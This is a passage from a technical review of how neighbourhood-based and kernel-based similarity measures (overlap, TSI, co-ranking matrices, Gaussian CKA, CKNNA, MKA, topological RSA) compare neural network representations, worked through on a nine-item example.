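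Near ties like this are more common in high-dimensional spaces, where distances between random points tend to be nearly the same. For points with 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, about two thirds of all distances are within 2.2% of the average, so a little noise can reorder many of them. The effect is usually weaker in real representations because, as Doimo notes, real data tend to vary along far fewer directions than the space has dimensions.

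Noise does not average out in this score, because adding it to one of two identical representations can only lower their overlap from 1. A modest score may therefore mean that two networks organise the inputs differently, or that many neighbours are nearly tied and noise has changed which ones count as nearest. Exact ties are worse, since the list of k nearest neighbours then depends on an arbitrary choice.

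Points that appear in very many neighbour lists can also distort the score. When Soares and colleagues moved 2% of the points far away, overlap fell almost to zero with neighbours ranked by inner product, but stayed near 1 with Euclidean distance.

### Scoring the order inside the lists

One remedy keeps the lists and compares the ranks of the neighbours they share. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure called rank similarity. A shared neighbour with ranks r and s contributes

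2 / [(1 + |r − s|)(r + s)]

and the sum over shared neighbours is divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of neighbours shared. Agreement about the closest neighbours counts most. At k = 2, every item has the same two neighbours in A and B but in the opposite order, so each neighbour contributes 1/3 and the score is (2/3)/(3/2), or 0.44. A against C scores 1.

Rank similarity alone can be misleading because it ignores neighbours that the lists do not share. Two lists of ten that share only their first neighbour score 1. Multiplying by their Jaccard overlap, here 1/19, corrects the score to about 0.05. Huh and colleagues tried two other scores that depend on order, one based on the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other and one based on the longest sequence the lists have in common. They found both too slow to compute in large batches.

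### Pointwise alignment uses every point

Because overlap is an average over points, one can inspect the value for each input and find the ones that two networks treat differently. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, designed a score for this purpose, called pointwise normalised kernel alignment (PNKA). It takes row i of each centred Gram matrix and computes the cosine similarity of the two rows:

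PNKA(i) = Kᵢ · Lᵢ / (‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖)

Kolling and colleagues call PNKA local because it scores individual inputs. But each score uses the input's similarities to every point, so PNKA is not local in the sense of focusing on nearby points. It also keeps the sizes of the similarities, not just their order, and its average over inputs behaves much like CKA.

When the items lie on a line, row i is the list of all the coordinates multiplied by the coordinate of item i. Every item therefore has the same PNKA, apart from its sign. Between A and B, every item scores 0.995, even though all of its nearest neighbours have changed. Between A and C, every item scores 0.03 or −0.03, including the three items in cluster 1, which have not moved.

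PNKA tracked neighbourhoods much better in a comparison of real networks. Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared them on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Images with higher PNKA shared more of their nearest neighbours across the two networks. Most images scored high, but on average about 710 scored below 0.85, and the networks' predictions disagreed most often on the low-scoring images. PNKA probably tracked neighbourhoods here because an image placed in a different category's cluster changes both its neighbours and its broad position. In the nine items, these two changes occur separately, and PNKA tracks the broad position.

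### Information imbalance has a direction

*Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) takes a different approach to the cut at rank k. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced information imbalance, which finds each point's nearest neighbour in one representation and asks how far down the ranking it falls in the other. *Do Machine-Learning Atomic Descriptors and Order Parameters Tell the Same Story?* (2022), a study of liquid water, writes it as

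Δ(X → Y) = (2/n) × (average rank in Y of each point's nearest neighbour in X)

If the nearest neighbours are the same, the average rank is 1 and the imbalance is 2/n, which is close to 0 for large n. If the two rankings are unrelated, the average rank is n/2 and the imbalance is about 1. In the nine-item example, the nearest neighbour in A always has rank 2 in B and rank 1 in C, so the imbalance is 0.44 from A to B and 0.22 from A to C, the lowest possible value for nine points. Overlap at k = 1 between A and B is zero, but information imbalance also reflects how far each neighbour moved in the ranking, which here is only one place.

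The imbalance can differ between the two directions. Suppose X records the position of points on a map and Y records only their longitude. Points that are close on the map have similar longitudes, so the imbalance from X to Y is low, but points with similar longitudes can be thousands of kilometres apart, so the imbalance from Y to X is high. This shows that X contains the information in Y but not the reverse. Overlap cannot show this because it is the same in both directions. *DADApy* (2022), which describes software for computing both measures, also points out this difference.

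*Physically-Relevant Information Learning in High-Dimensional Time-Derivatives Spaces* (2026) interprets an imbalance of 0 as equivalent information, but the map example shows that equivalence requires low values in both directions. The measure is still local in one of the two spaces, because it starts from nearest neighbours there. *Maximally informative feature selection using Information Imbalance* (2024) gives this locality as a reason why the choice of distance formula matters little, since different formulas tend to agree more about near neighbours than about far pairs.

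### Ordinal similarity uses order at every distance

Soares and colleagues defined two scores using the triplets and quadruplets described earlier. The triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of triplets on which two representations agree. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is the same share for comparisons between two pairs with no point in common. In the earlier four-point example, TSI is 1 and QSI is 1/3.

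A TSI of 0.8 means that 80% of the triplet comparisons agree. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 regardless of the number of points or dimensions, provided that ties are rare. Outliers have a limited effect because most triplets do not contain one. If 2% of the points move arbitrarily far, about 94% of triplets include none of them, so the TSI between the original and altered representations cannot fall below about 0.94.

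With nine items there are 252 triplets. A and B disagree on 27 of them, which gives a TSI of 0.89. A and C disagree on 99, which gives 0.61.

| Measure | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap or Jaccard overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle-kNN, k = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rank similarity, k = 2 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Information imbalance (lower means more similar) | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| PNKA, average over items | 0.995 | 0.01 |
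| TSI (about 0.5 by chance) | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Like overlap, TSI uses only order, but it rates B as more similar to A, as the distance-based measures do, because most triplets involve distant points. Soares and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, TSI is 1 exactly when overlap is 1 at every k. For imperfect agreement, they prove that TSI cannot exceed a weighted average of the overlaps at all values of k, with weights proportional to k. With 1,000 points, the overlaps from k = 1 to k = 10 together have about 0.01% of the weight. Reversing the order of every point's twenty nearest neighbours, which barely changed rank correlation, also lowers TSI only to 0.9996.

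## How neighbourhood size changes what overlap measures

Raising the neighbourhood size k makes overlap include points that are farther away, but it doesn't turn overlap into RSA or CKA, and at the largest possible k the score contains no information. Papers commonly say that raising k turns overlap from a local measure into a global one, which is therefore only half true. Gröger and colleagues, for example, describe k as controlling sensitivity to local versus global structure.

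### The limit at k = n − 1

Each of n points has n − 1 possible neighbours, so at k = n − 1 the two neighbour lists for each point contain the same points and overlap is 1. This holds for any two representations, even if one consists of random numbers. In the nine-item example, A and C have an overlap of 1 at k = 8, although their linear CKA is 0.001. Koepke and colleagues plot overlap between image and text representations against k and point out that it trivially reaches 1 as k approaches the full number of points.

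RSA and CKA also use every pair, but they keep a number for each one. Overlap keeps only whether a point is on the list, so once every point is on it there is nothing left to compare. (CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, does approach CKA as k grows, because it keeps the similarity values.)

The lowest possible overlap rises above zero well before this limit. Two lists of k points chosen from the same n − 1 candidates must share at least 2k − (n − 1) points. With nine items there are eight candidates, so two lists of five always share at least two, and overlap at k = 5 can't be lower than 0.4.

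### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two representations X and Y are unrelated. The k nearest neighbours of point i in Y are then a random selection from the other n − 1 points, whatever its list in X contains. Each neighbour on the X list therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being on the Y list. There are k such neighbours, so the expected number shared is k²/(n − 1). Dividing by k gives the expected overlap:

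chance level = k/(n − 1)

Gröger and colleagues prove this for independent random samples. The same argument works for any two fixed representations when their points are re-paired at random, so clusters, outliers and the number of dimensions do not affect the expected score.

Gröger and colleagues also derive the variance of the number of neighbours a single point shares by chance, which is k²(n − 1 − k)² / [(n − 1)²(n − 2)]. With n = 1,024 inputs and k = 10 neighbours, a point shares 0.098 neighbours by chance on average, with a standard deviation of 0.31, and about nine in ten points share none. The chance level for the whole score is 0.0098. If the points varied independently, averaging over all 1,024 would typically bring the score within 0.001 of that level. They note that independence is an extra assumption, and clusters can violate it.

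Subtracting the chance level and rescaling gives an adjusted score:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − c) / (1 − c), where c = k/(n − 1)

The corrected overlap is 1 for identical lists, 0 on average for unrelated representations, and negative when lists share fewer points than expected by chance. It is undefined at k = n − 1, where the formula becomes 0/0. Koepke and colleagues use the same correction but set the chance level to k/n instead of k/(n − 1). The difference is negligible for 1,024 inputs, but with nine inputs and k = 5, the chance level would be 0.56 instead of 0.625.

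The adjustment for chance matters little when k is a small fraction of n. At k = 10 with 1,024 inputs, it changes a score by less than 0.01. At k = 100 the chance level is 0.098, so the adjustment lowers an overlap of 0.30 to 0.22. At k = 512, half of each list matches by chance.

Dividing by the chance level instead of subtracting it can reverse a comparison between two values of k. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA on 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, Koepke and colleagues found an overlap of 0.058 at k = 1 and 0.135 at k = 10. Agreement looks stronger at k = 10 on the adjusted scores, which are 0.057 and 0.126, but stronger at k = 1 when the overlaps are expressed as multiples of chance, which are 59 and 14. Koepke and colleagues argue against relying on such multiples, because identical representations have an overlap of 1 at every k, and an overlap can be many times a tiny chance level and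 still be close to zero.

### The whole curve for nine items

The following table gives the overlap of A with B and with C at every possible k.

| k | Chance level | A against B | Adjusted | A against C | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
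| 6 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 | undefined |

At k = 1 and k = 2, every list fits inside the item's own cluster, which C leaves unchanged, so A and C agree perfectly. From k = 3, the lists also include items from the nearest other cluster, which for a1 is cluster 2 in A and cluster 3 in C. At k = 5, each list contains the rest of the item's own cluster and all of the next one. The two lists for a1 then share only b1 and c1. Every other item's lists also share only the other two members of its cluster, so overlap is 2/5, the lowest value possible at that k.

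At mid-range values of k, overlap therefore depends on how clusters are arranged. Suppose each cluster has m points and lies far from the others. At k = m − 1, a point's list contains only the rest of its own cluster, so the score shows whether the clusters have the same members in both representations. At k = 2m − 1, the list also contains all of the nearest other cluster. If every point's nearest other cluster differs between the two representations, overlap falls to (m − 1)/(2m − 1), a little under one half. In real data, clusters vary in size and are not cleanly separated, so the score changes more gradually with k.

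The score of 0.5 at k = 4 equals the chance level, even though A and C are related. Each item keeps its two nearest neighbours and loses the next two, and these effects happen to cancel. An adjusted score near zero at one value of k is therefore weak evidence that two representations have nothing in common.

Even the full curve of overlap against k doesn't show how far apart points are. For example, moving cluster 3 in A from 40 to 400 would leave the overlap between the new A and the original at 1 for every k.

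### Large lists compare the farthest points

When k is more than half of n − 1, it is easier to look at the points left off each list, which are the m = n − 1 − k farthest points. If the two sets of farthest points have f members in common, together they contain 2m − f different points. The two lists of nearest neighbours share all the other points, so they have n − 1 − 2m + f in common. Adjusted overlap is therefore exactly the same whether it is calculated from the nearest neighbours or from the farthest points.

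Adjusted overlap for the k nearest neighbours therefore always equals adjusted overlap for the n − 1 − k farthest. At k = 7 in the example, it depends only on how many items have the same farthest item in both representations. The three items in cluster 3 have a1 as their farthest item in both A and B, while the other six each have a different farthest item in A than in B. Adjusting this agreement of 3/9 for a chance level of 1/8 gives the 0.24 in the table.

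As the neighbourhood size k rises, the boundary between points on and off the neighbour list moves from the nearest points to the farthest. The overlap score at any single k does not combine information about near, middle and far pairs the way RSA does. Getting a global score from neighbour lists requires combining many values of k, as the upper limit on the triplet similarity index does.

### The co-ranking matrix

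Statisticians studied this curve long before the debate about neural networks, in work on dimensionality reduction, which maps high-dimensional data onto a plane so that people can look at it. The original data and the map are two representations of the same points, and the statisticians wanted to know how well the map preserves neighbourhoods.

Lee and Verleysen (2008), in *Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods*, put the information needed to compute overlap at every neighbourhood size k into one table, the co-ranking matrix. For n points, it has n − 1 rows and columns. The entry in row r and column s counts the points whose r-th nearest neighbour in one representation is their s-th nearest in the other. Every row and column adds up to n. If all the rankings agree, all the counts lie on the diagonal.

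Overlap at k is the sum of the top-left block of k rows and k columns, divided by kn. For A and B, no item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the entry in row 1, column 1 is 0. The first and second neighbours swap ranks for all 9 items, so the entries in row 1, column 2 and row 2, column 1 are both 9. The block for k = 2 therefore adds up to 18, and overlap is 18/(2 × 9), or 1. For A and C, the first two diagonal entries are both 9, but every neighbour ranked 3 to 5 in A is ranked 6 to 8 in C. The block for k = 5 therefore still adds up to 18, and overlap is 18/45, or 0.4.

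The matrix also shows the direction of each error. Lee and Verleysen call an error an intrusion when a point ranks closer on the map than in the data, and an extrusion when it ranks farther away. Because each neighbour list has a fixed length, the number of points that wrongly enter the lists always equals the number that wrongly drop out, so counting these errors can't show which kind a map tends to make. Two earlier measures, trustworthiness and continuity, therefore weight each wrongly added or lost neighbour by how far its rank lies outside the list. Lee and Verleysen consider such weights somewhat arbitrary and instead compare how many points move up and how many move down while staying on the list.

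They tested these ideas on 1,000 points from the surface of a sphere, which no flat map can reproduce without distortion. Sammon's mapping flattened the two halves of the sphere onto each other, while curvilinear component analysis tore the surface open. Tearing preserved small neighbourhoods better, but the two overlap curves crossed at about k = 500, and above that Sammon's mapping had the higher overlap. A researcher who looked at only one value of k could have preferred either method, depending on which value they chose.

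Lee and Verleysen also added noise to the points, with a standard deviation of 5% of the sphere's radius. This clearly changed the curves at small k, but the difference disappeared as k increased. A low score at k = 1 may therefore come from noise that has little effect on larger neighbourhoods.

### Turning the curve into one number

*Local Multidimensional Scaling for Nonlinear Dimension Reduction, Graph Drawing and Proximity Analysis* (Chen and Buja, 2008) uses the local continuity meta-criterion, which is overlap minus k/(n − 1). It also proposes a version for individual points, which can show where a map is locally poor. Unlike adjusted overlap, the criterion is not rescaled, so even a perfect map scores only 1 − k/(n − 1), which falls as k grows.

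Lee and Verleysen (2010), in *Scale-independent quality criteria for dimensionality reduction*, split the curve at the k where this criterion is highest. They call the average overlap up to that k the local score and the average from that k onwards the global score. They recommend ranking maps by the local score and using the global score only to break ties.

The method removes the need to choose k by hand, but it sets a separate dividing point for each map's curve. In a repeat of the sphere test, the curve for the torn map was divided at k = 1 and the curve for the crushed map at k = 86. The torn map's global score of 0.84 is an average over its entire curve, while the crushed map's score of 0.81 leaves out its smallest neighbourhoods.

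A map's rank can depend heavily on the choice of summary. Lee and Verleysen compared twelve maps of 1,000 handwritten digits, several of them made with t-SNE, a method that concentrates on preserving near neighbours. One t-SNE map had the best local score, at 0.61, but only the tenth-best average over all values of k, at 0.74.

Later work uses the adjusted score instead. Kraemer, in *R_NX*, a page of software documentation, writes it in an equivalent form, [(n − 1) × overlap − k] / (n − 1 − k). A common way to summarise its curve is the area beneath it when k is on a logarithmic axis. The formula given by Kraemer, in *AUC_ln_K*, is

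area = Σ (adjusted overlap at k) / k, divided by Σ 1/k

where both sums go from k = 1 to k = n − 2. The range from 10 to 20 then counts about as much as the range from 100 to 200. With 1,024 inputs, the first ten values of k have 39% of the weight, compared with 1% in a plain average.

These summaries disagree about whether B or C is more similar to A:

| Summary | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
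| Average overlap over all k | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| k at which the curve divides | 2 | 1 |
| Local score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Global score | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Area on a logarithmic axis | 0.44 | 0.56 |

From the same overlap values, the plain average favours B and the logarithmic area favours C. They differ because they give different weight to k = 1, where B has no correct neighbours and C has all of them. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization of high dimensional* (2023) describes average overlap as the consensus measure for judging maps, but says only that the area "supposedly" uses the most appropriate weights. The caution is justified, because giving each doubling of k equal weight is a convention, and different weights would be needed to assess broad layout.

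### Two jobs for one number

*How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues, 2011) criticised the use of k to set both which neighbours are close enough to matter and which changes in rank count as errors. A change in rank lowers the score only if it moves a point across the cut at rank k.

Their example is a row of 20 equally spaced points in which pairs of points swap places. Although no rank changes by more than 4, the errors continue as k increases because some swaps always fall across the boundary of a neighbour list.

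The same effect explains the dips in the curve for A and B. Overlap reaches 1 at k = 2, then falls to 0.78 at k = 3, because the third neighbour on some lists is b of a neighbouring cluster in one representation and c in the other. Overlap rises again at k = 5, when the lists contain both. A drop in overlap as k increases therefore does not necessarily mean that the broad layout differs.

Lueks and colleagues proposed two separate settings, one for which ranks matter and another for how large a rank change to tolerate. No rank changes by more than one between A and B, so with a tolerance of one rank, A and B would agree perfectly at every neighbourhood size. Some ranks change by five between A and C.

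### Choosing and reporting k

Most recent comparisons of neural networks use k = 10, following Huh and colleagues, who had about 1,000 inputs. Gröger and colleagues kept this value for their main results on 1,024 inputs, where ten neighbours are about 1% of the other 1,023 inputs. Whether a neighbourhood of this size is local depends on the data, and Koepke and colleagues argue that on this dataset it captures only coarse structure.

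A neighbourhood size of k = 10 is hard to interpret without n, the number of inputs, because it covers 10% of a set of 100 points but 0.001% of a set of a million. Stating k as a fraction of n shows how much of the set each neighbour list covers and gives the approximate chance level of overlap. This matters most when studies use different numbers of inputs, since a fixed k covers a smaller share of a larger set. For this reason, Koepke and colleagues report scores at k = n/100 as well as at k = 1 and k = 10.

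Giving k as a fraction of n is still not enough if the inputs fall into groups. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images in ten categories of 1,000, so 1% is 100 neighbours, a tenth of a category, and the score can depend entirely on relations within categories. For a set of 5,000 ImageNet images with five from each of 1,000 categories, 1% is 50 neighbours. At least 46 of them must come from other categories, so the score must depend mostly on relations between categories. A useful report therefore gives k, n and the typical group size, if there is one.

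A comparison should report the adjusted score at several values of k. For 1,000 inputs, a reasonable set would be 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. If one pair of networks scores higher than another at all of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of these values is used. If the order changes, the values where it changes suggest which neighbourhood sizes are responsible. Choosing the values before seeing the scores prevents researchers from picking the k that gives the clearest trend.

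The extra values take little extra computation for a set of this size. Most of the computing time goes to sorting the distances from each point, which scales as n² log n, and the sorted lists then give overlap at every k. For a million inputs, the full matrix would have about a trillion distances, so researchers usually search for a limited number of nearest neighbours and can compute the curve only up to that k.

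## Kernel widths, masks and thresholds that set the scale

Neighbourhood overlap uses only the order of distances, whatever the value of k. Researchers who want to compare the distances among nearby points instead modify CKA or RSA to reduce the influence of far pairs. They can let similarity fall off with distance, delete pairs that are not near neighbours, or treat all distances above a threshold as equal. Each method needs a setting that determines which points count as near, and changing that setting can reverse the result.

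### Gaussian kernels

Linear CKA compares inner products. Kornblith and colleagues also tried CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which gives two points at distance d the similarity

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel is 1 at distance 0, 0.61 at distance σ and 0.01 at distance 3σ, where σ is the kernel bandwidth. The calculation then centres the two tables of similarities and takes their cosine, as before. Most papers set σ as a multiple of the median distance within each representation, so that the overall scale of the vectors doesn't matter.

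As the kernel width σ approaches zero, the similarity between any two distinct points approaches zero, while each point keeps a similarity of 1 with itself. Both similarity matrices therefore approach the identity matrix, and CKA approaches 1 for any two representations, even unrelated ones.

At the other extreme, as the kernel widens, Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA, as Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*. For small u, exp(−u) is approximately 1 − u, so with a wide kernel each similarity is approximately 1 − d²/2σ². Centring removes the constant 1 and turns the table of −d²/2 values into the centred Gram matrix, which is still divided by σ². The cosine cancels this division, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The proof depends on centring. In Alvarez's two-point example, the uncentred score is 0.80 with a linear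 kernel and 1 with a Gaussian kernel of any width.

How wide a kernel must be to be close to linear depends on the eccentricity ρ, the largest distance between any two points in a representation divided by the median distance. With the kernel width σ in units of the median, Alvarez bounds the error of the linear approximation by a constant times (ρ/σ)². At σ = ρ, the width equals the largest distance, so a kernel wider than the whole representation is close to linear.

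Alvarez checked this by comparing hidden layers of small networks trained on twelve datasets, with 50 training runs for each dataset and network width. Gaussian and linear CKA differed noticeably almost only when σ was below ρ. On several datasets they differed little at any bandwidth, so a σ below ρ doesn't guarantee a difference. In high-dimensional spaces, where distances tend to be similar, ρ can be close to 1, and Gaussian CKA with a bandwidth equal to the median distance may already be close to linear CKA. This may be why Kornblith and colleagues found similar results with the two kernels in most experiments.

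*Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) explains the result geometrically. The Gaussian similarity of two points is their inner product after mapping into an infinite-dimensional space. As σ grows, the mapped points approach a scaled copy of the original arrangement. Other methods that rely on distances in that space should therefore become linear too, and Alvarez proved this for principal component analysis.

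In the nine-item example, the median distance is 20 and the largest is 43. The bandwidth decides whether B or C is more similar to A:

| Bandwidth σ | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| 43 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Very large (linear CKA) | 0.99 | 0.001 |

At σ = 1, only items in the same cluster have noticeable similarity, so moving whole clusters does not lower the score. At σ = 10, the similarity between items in clusters 1 and 2 of A is also noticeable, and C's score starts to fall. B's score never falls below about 0.75, even though every nearest neighbour has changed, because the diagonal of 1s is the same in both tables.

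### Two accounts of the same network

*Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues, 2020) gave an early demonstration of how much the bandwidth matters. It compared the layers of the image classifier ResNet152 with the output layer, using 5,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of 50 categories. Linear CKA with the output rose steadily from the early layers onwards, while neighbourhood overlap rose sharply near the end. In the main experiment, with 90,000 images, overlap stayed close to zero up to layer 142, then reached 0.35 at layer 151 and 0.73 at layer 152.

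Gaussian CKA followed the overlap curve when Doimo and colleagues set the bandwidth to 0.2 times the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour. They tried bandwidths from 0.1 to 2 times that distance and found that narrower kernels produced sharper transitions. For the same images in the same network, the transition therefore looked gradual with one kernel and abrupt with another. They suggest that linear CKA rises once broad groups of categories separate, whereas overlap rises only when the individual categories do.

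Their bandwidth is so narrow that, by the formula above, a point and a neighbour at the average nearest-neighbour distance have a similarity of about 0.000004. At that width, ordinary CKA would compare two matrices close to the identity, and its score would be close to 1 at almost every layer. The low scores in early layers suggest that the calculation left out the diagonal or defined the width differently.

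Leaving out the diagonal removes the false agreement, but the closest pairs then dominate the sum as σ shrinks, until the score depends on little more than the single closest pair in each representation. A single σ also suits dense and sparse regions poorly, because a width that gives ten neighbours to a point in a dense cluster may give none to an isolated point. Gröger and colleagues swept the bandwidth as part of their 2026 test of local convergence.

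### CKNNA keeps only shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues proposed centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) as a bridge between neighbourhood overlap and CKA. It multiplies the centred similarities K(i, j) and L(i, j) as CKA does, but adds up only some of the products:

Align(K, L) = Σ α(i, j) K(i, j) L(i, j)

CKNNA = Align(K, L) / √[Align(K, K) × Align(L, L)]

The mask α(i, j) is 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both representations, and 0 otherwise. A point is never its own neighbour. Huh and colleagues point out that replacing every product in Align(K, L) with 1 gives n × k × overlap, because the sum then counts the shared neighbours.

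Later papers define the score in different ways because the original formula doesn't specify which mask applies to Align(K, K) and Align(L, L). Soares and colleagues and *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting in language models, use the shared-neighbour mask in all three terms. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026), a study of robot control, builds a separate mask for each term, so Align(K, K) includes all k neighbours in the first representation, shared or not.

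Using one mask throughout instead of separate masks can greatly change the CKNNA score. Suppose each point has ten neighbours in each representation, only one of them shared, and all neighbours have the same similarity. With one mask throughout, CKNNA is 1, because the formula leaves out the nine neighbours that aren't shared. With separate masks it is 0.1, the same as overlap. Only the version with separate masks reduces to overlap when all the products are equal, so it better fits the aim of connecting CKA with neighbour overlap.

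Papers also differ in how they centre the similarities. Huh and colleagues subtract only each row's mean, as does *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), whereas *RL's Razor* centres both rows and columns. The two methods agree if one first subtracts the average vector from every vector. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* (2026) masks the similarity matrices before applying the CKA formula. If centring comes after the mask, the entries for masked pairs can become nonzero again.

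At k = n − 1 the mask includes every pair of different points. The result is close to the usual CKA, which also includes the diagonal, though several of these papers equate the two. When the vectors have similar lengths, the diagonal accounts for about D/n of the sum Σ K(i, j)², where D is the effective number of dimensions. With 1,000 inputs and D = 100, that is about 10%. Without the diagonal, the score can also be negative.

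The nine items show another difference from overlap. These scores use separate masks:

| k | Overlap, A and B | CKNNA, A and B | Overlap, A and C | CKNNA, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.997 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −0.07 |

At k = 1, each point has the same nearest neighbour at the same distance in A and C, yet CKNNA is only 0.37. The mask selects near pairs but keeps their centred inner products, which change when a whole cluster moves. CKNNA therefore retains global information at every k. The effect should be weaker in real networks when all points are at similar distances from their average, because the inner products for near neighbours are then also similar.

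Evidence on the choice of k is mixed. Huh and colleagues varied k on 1,024 image-caption pairs and found that the rise in agreement between vision and language models was consistent at small k but much less clear at large k. They divided each trend by its standard deviation, so this comparison measures the trends' consistency, not their size. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) found on one dataset of materials that CKNNA rose steadily with k while the ranking of model pairs hardly changed. *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment* found that its trend was the same at four values of k. Rankings may therefore stay similar when k changes, but raw CKNNA scores at different k are not comparable.

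### A separate width for every point

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, combine a neighbour list with a kernel whose width adapts to each point. They borrow the kernel from UMAP, a popular method for drawing two-dimensional maps of data. In their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), the similarity of point i to point j is

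exp(−(d(i, j) − mᵢ) / σᵢ)

if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i, and 0 otherwise. Here mᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always has a similarity of 1. One then adjusts σᵢ until the row adds up to a fixed total c, the same for every point.

MKA subtracts each row's mean and takes the cosine of the two tables. Because every row has the same total, this simplifies to

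MKA = (Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) − c²) / √[(Σ K(i, j)² − c²) × (Σ L(i, j)² − c²)]

If all k neighbours had a similarity of 1, c would be k, and MKA would equal neighbourhood overlap adjusted for a chance level of k/n. MKA is thus a version of adjusted overlap in which closer neighbours count more. A and C score 1 at k = 2 because the kernel uses only distances to near neighbours, which are identical in A and C.

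The adaptive width discards some distance information. If one cluster expands tenfold and its members keep the same neighbours, every d(i, j) − mᵢ within it grows tenfold and so does σᵢ, so the similarities stay the same. MKA can therefore compare regions of different density but can't detect a change in density.

Islam and colleagues compared MKA with Gaussian CKA at wide and narrow bandwidths, and with an intermediate version called kCKA. kCKA applies a Gaussian kernel only to the distances between each point and its k nearest neighbours, and sets the bandwidth to the median of those distances. One test used 1,000 points along two curves, a spiral and an S-shape, which differ in outline but place the points in the same order. CKA with the median distance as its bandwidth scored this pair lower than pairs in which the S-shape folded over itself and lost that order. Narrow-bandwidth CKA,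 kCKA and MKA all scored the pair with matching order highest.

Another test used 500 points on five concentric rings, which collapsed one after another until a single ring remained. A good measure should report less similarity to the original at each stage. CKA with the median bandwidth failed, kCKA succeeded only at small k, and MKA ranked the stages correctly at every k tested. The fixed row total probably explains MKA's result. In UMAP the total is log₂ k, so raising k from 10 to 1,000 only triples it, from 3.3 to 10, and most of the weight stays on the closest neighbours. The same property makes k a weak control, so a researcher can't examine larger scales simply by raising it.

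They also repeated the experiment in which two groups of points move apart while keeping their internal arrangement. Davari and colleagues had found that CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel was stable under this change, but in the new experiment CKA failed even with a narrow bandwidth, whereas MKA and kCKA settled at high scores. The way the bandwidth was set may explain the conflict. When the two groups are the same size, slightly more than half of all pairs span the two groups, so the median distance grows as the groups separate. A bandwidth set to a fixed fraction of the median grows with it and soon covers each group entirely.

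Results on trained networks were more mixed. Islam and colleagues used ReSi, a benchmark with six tests, one of which checks whether a measure can distinguish networks trained with different amounts of label noise. MKA had the best average rank for vision models, narrowly ahead of kCKA. CKA was clearly best for language models, and the local measures were about equal for networks that process graphs. Despite its top rank for vision models, MKA had weak correlations on the test that relates similarity to differences in accuracy, ranging from −0.23 to 0.26 across seven vision architectures and four values of k.

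MKA also weakened the block structure that Nguyen and colleagues had traced to a few dominant images. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the blocks were clear with CKA, fainter with kCKA and absent from the later layers with MKA. We would expect this from a measure that caps the influence of every point, but the comparison doesn't show which heatmap better describes the network's computation.

### Topological RSA compresses both ends

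Lin and Kriegeskorte's topological RSA transforms the distances themselves. It has two thresholds, a lower one l and an upper one u:

- Distances of l or less become 0.
- Distances of u or more become 1.
- A distance d between them becomes (d − l) / (u − l).

The transformed table then replaces the RDM in an ordinary RSA. Setting l to 0 and u to the largest distance only rescales the RDM. Setting l equal to u leaves a table of 0s and 1s that records only which points are neighbours, and their shared value sets the scale.

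Lin and Kriegeskorte use the lower threshold to deal with noise. When measurements are noisy, as they are in brain imaging, the difference between two very small distances may be mostly error. They justify the upper threshold by arguing that large distances matter less to what a brain area or network can compute. Moving perfectly distinguishable stimuli further apart doesn't make them easier to distinguish, and in a high-dimensional space a linear boundary can usually divide randomly placed clusters into any two groups, whatever their exact positions.

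Lin and Kriegeskorte also compare a representation to a storage room, where related things need to be together but unrelated things only need to be apart. There is only one direction towards a given place and many directions away from it, especially in high dimensions. They therefore hypothesize that two networks that solve the same task could agree on which stimuli are close but differ on how far apart the rest are.

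With the nine items, the thresholds can produce almost any verdict. The scores below are ordinary correlations between the transformed tables:

| l and u | What remains | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 43 | All distances | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 1 and 3 | Distances within clusters | 0.06 | 1 |
| 3 and 7 | Which items share a cluster | 1 | 1 |
| 13 and 27 | Which clusters are close together | 1 | 0 |

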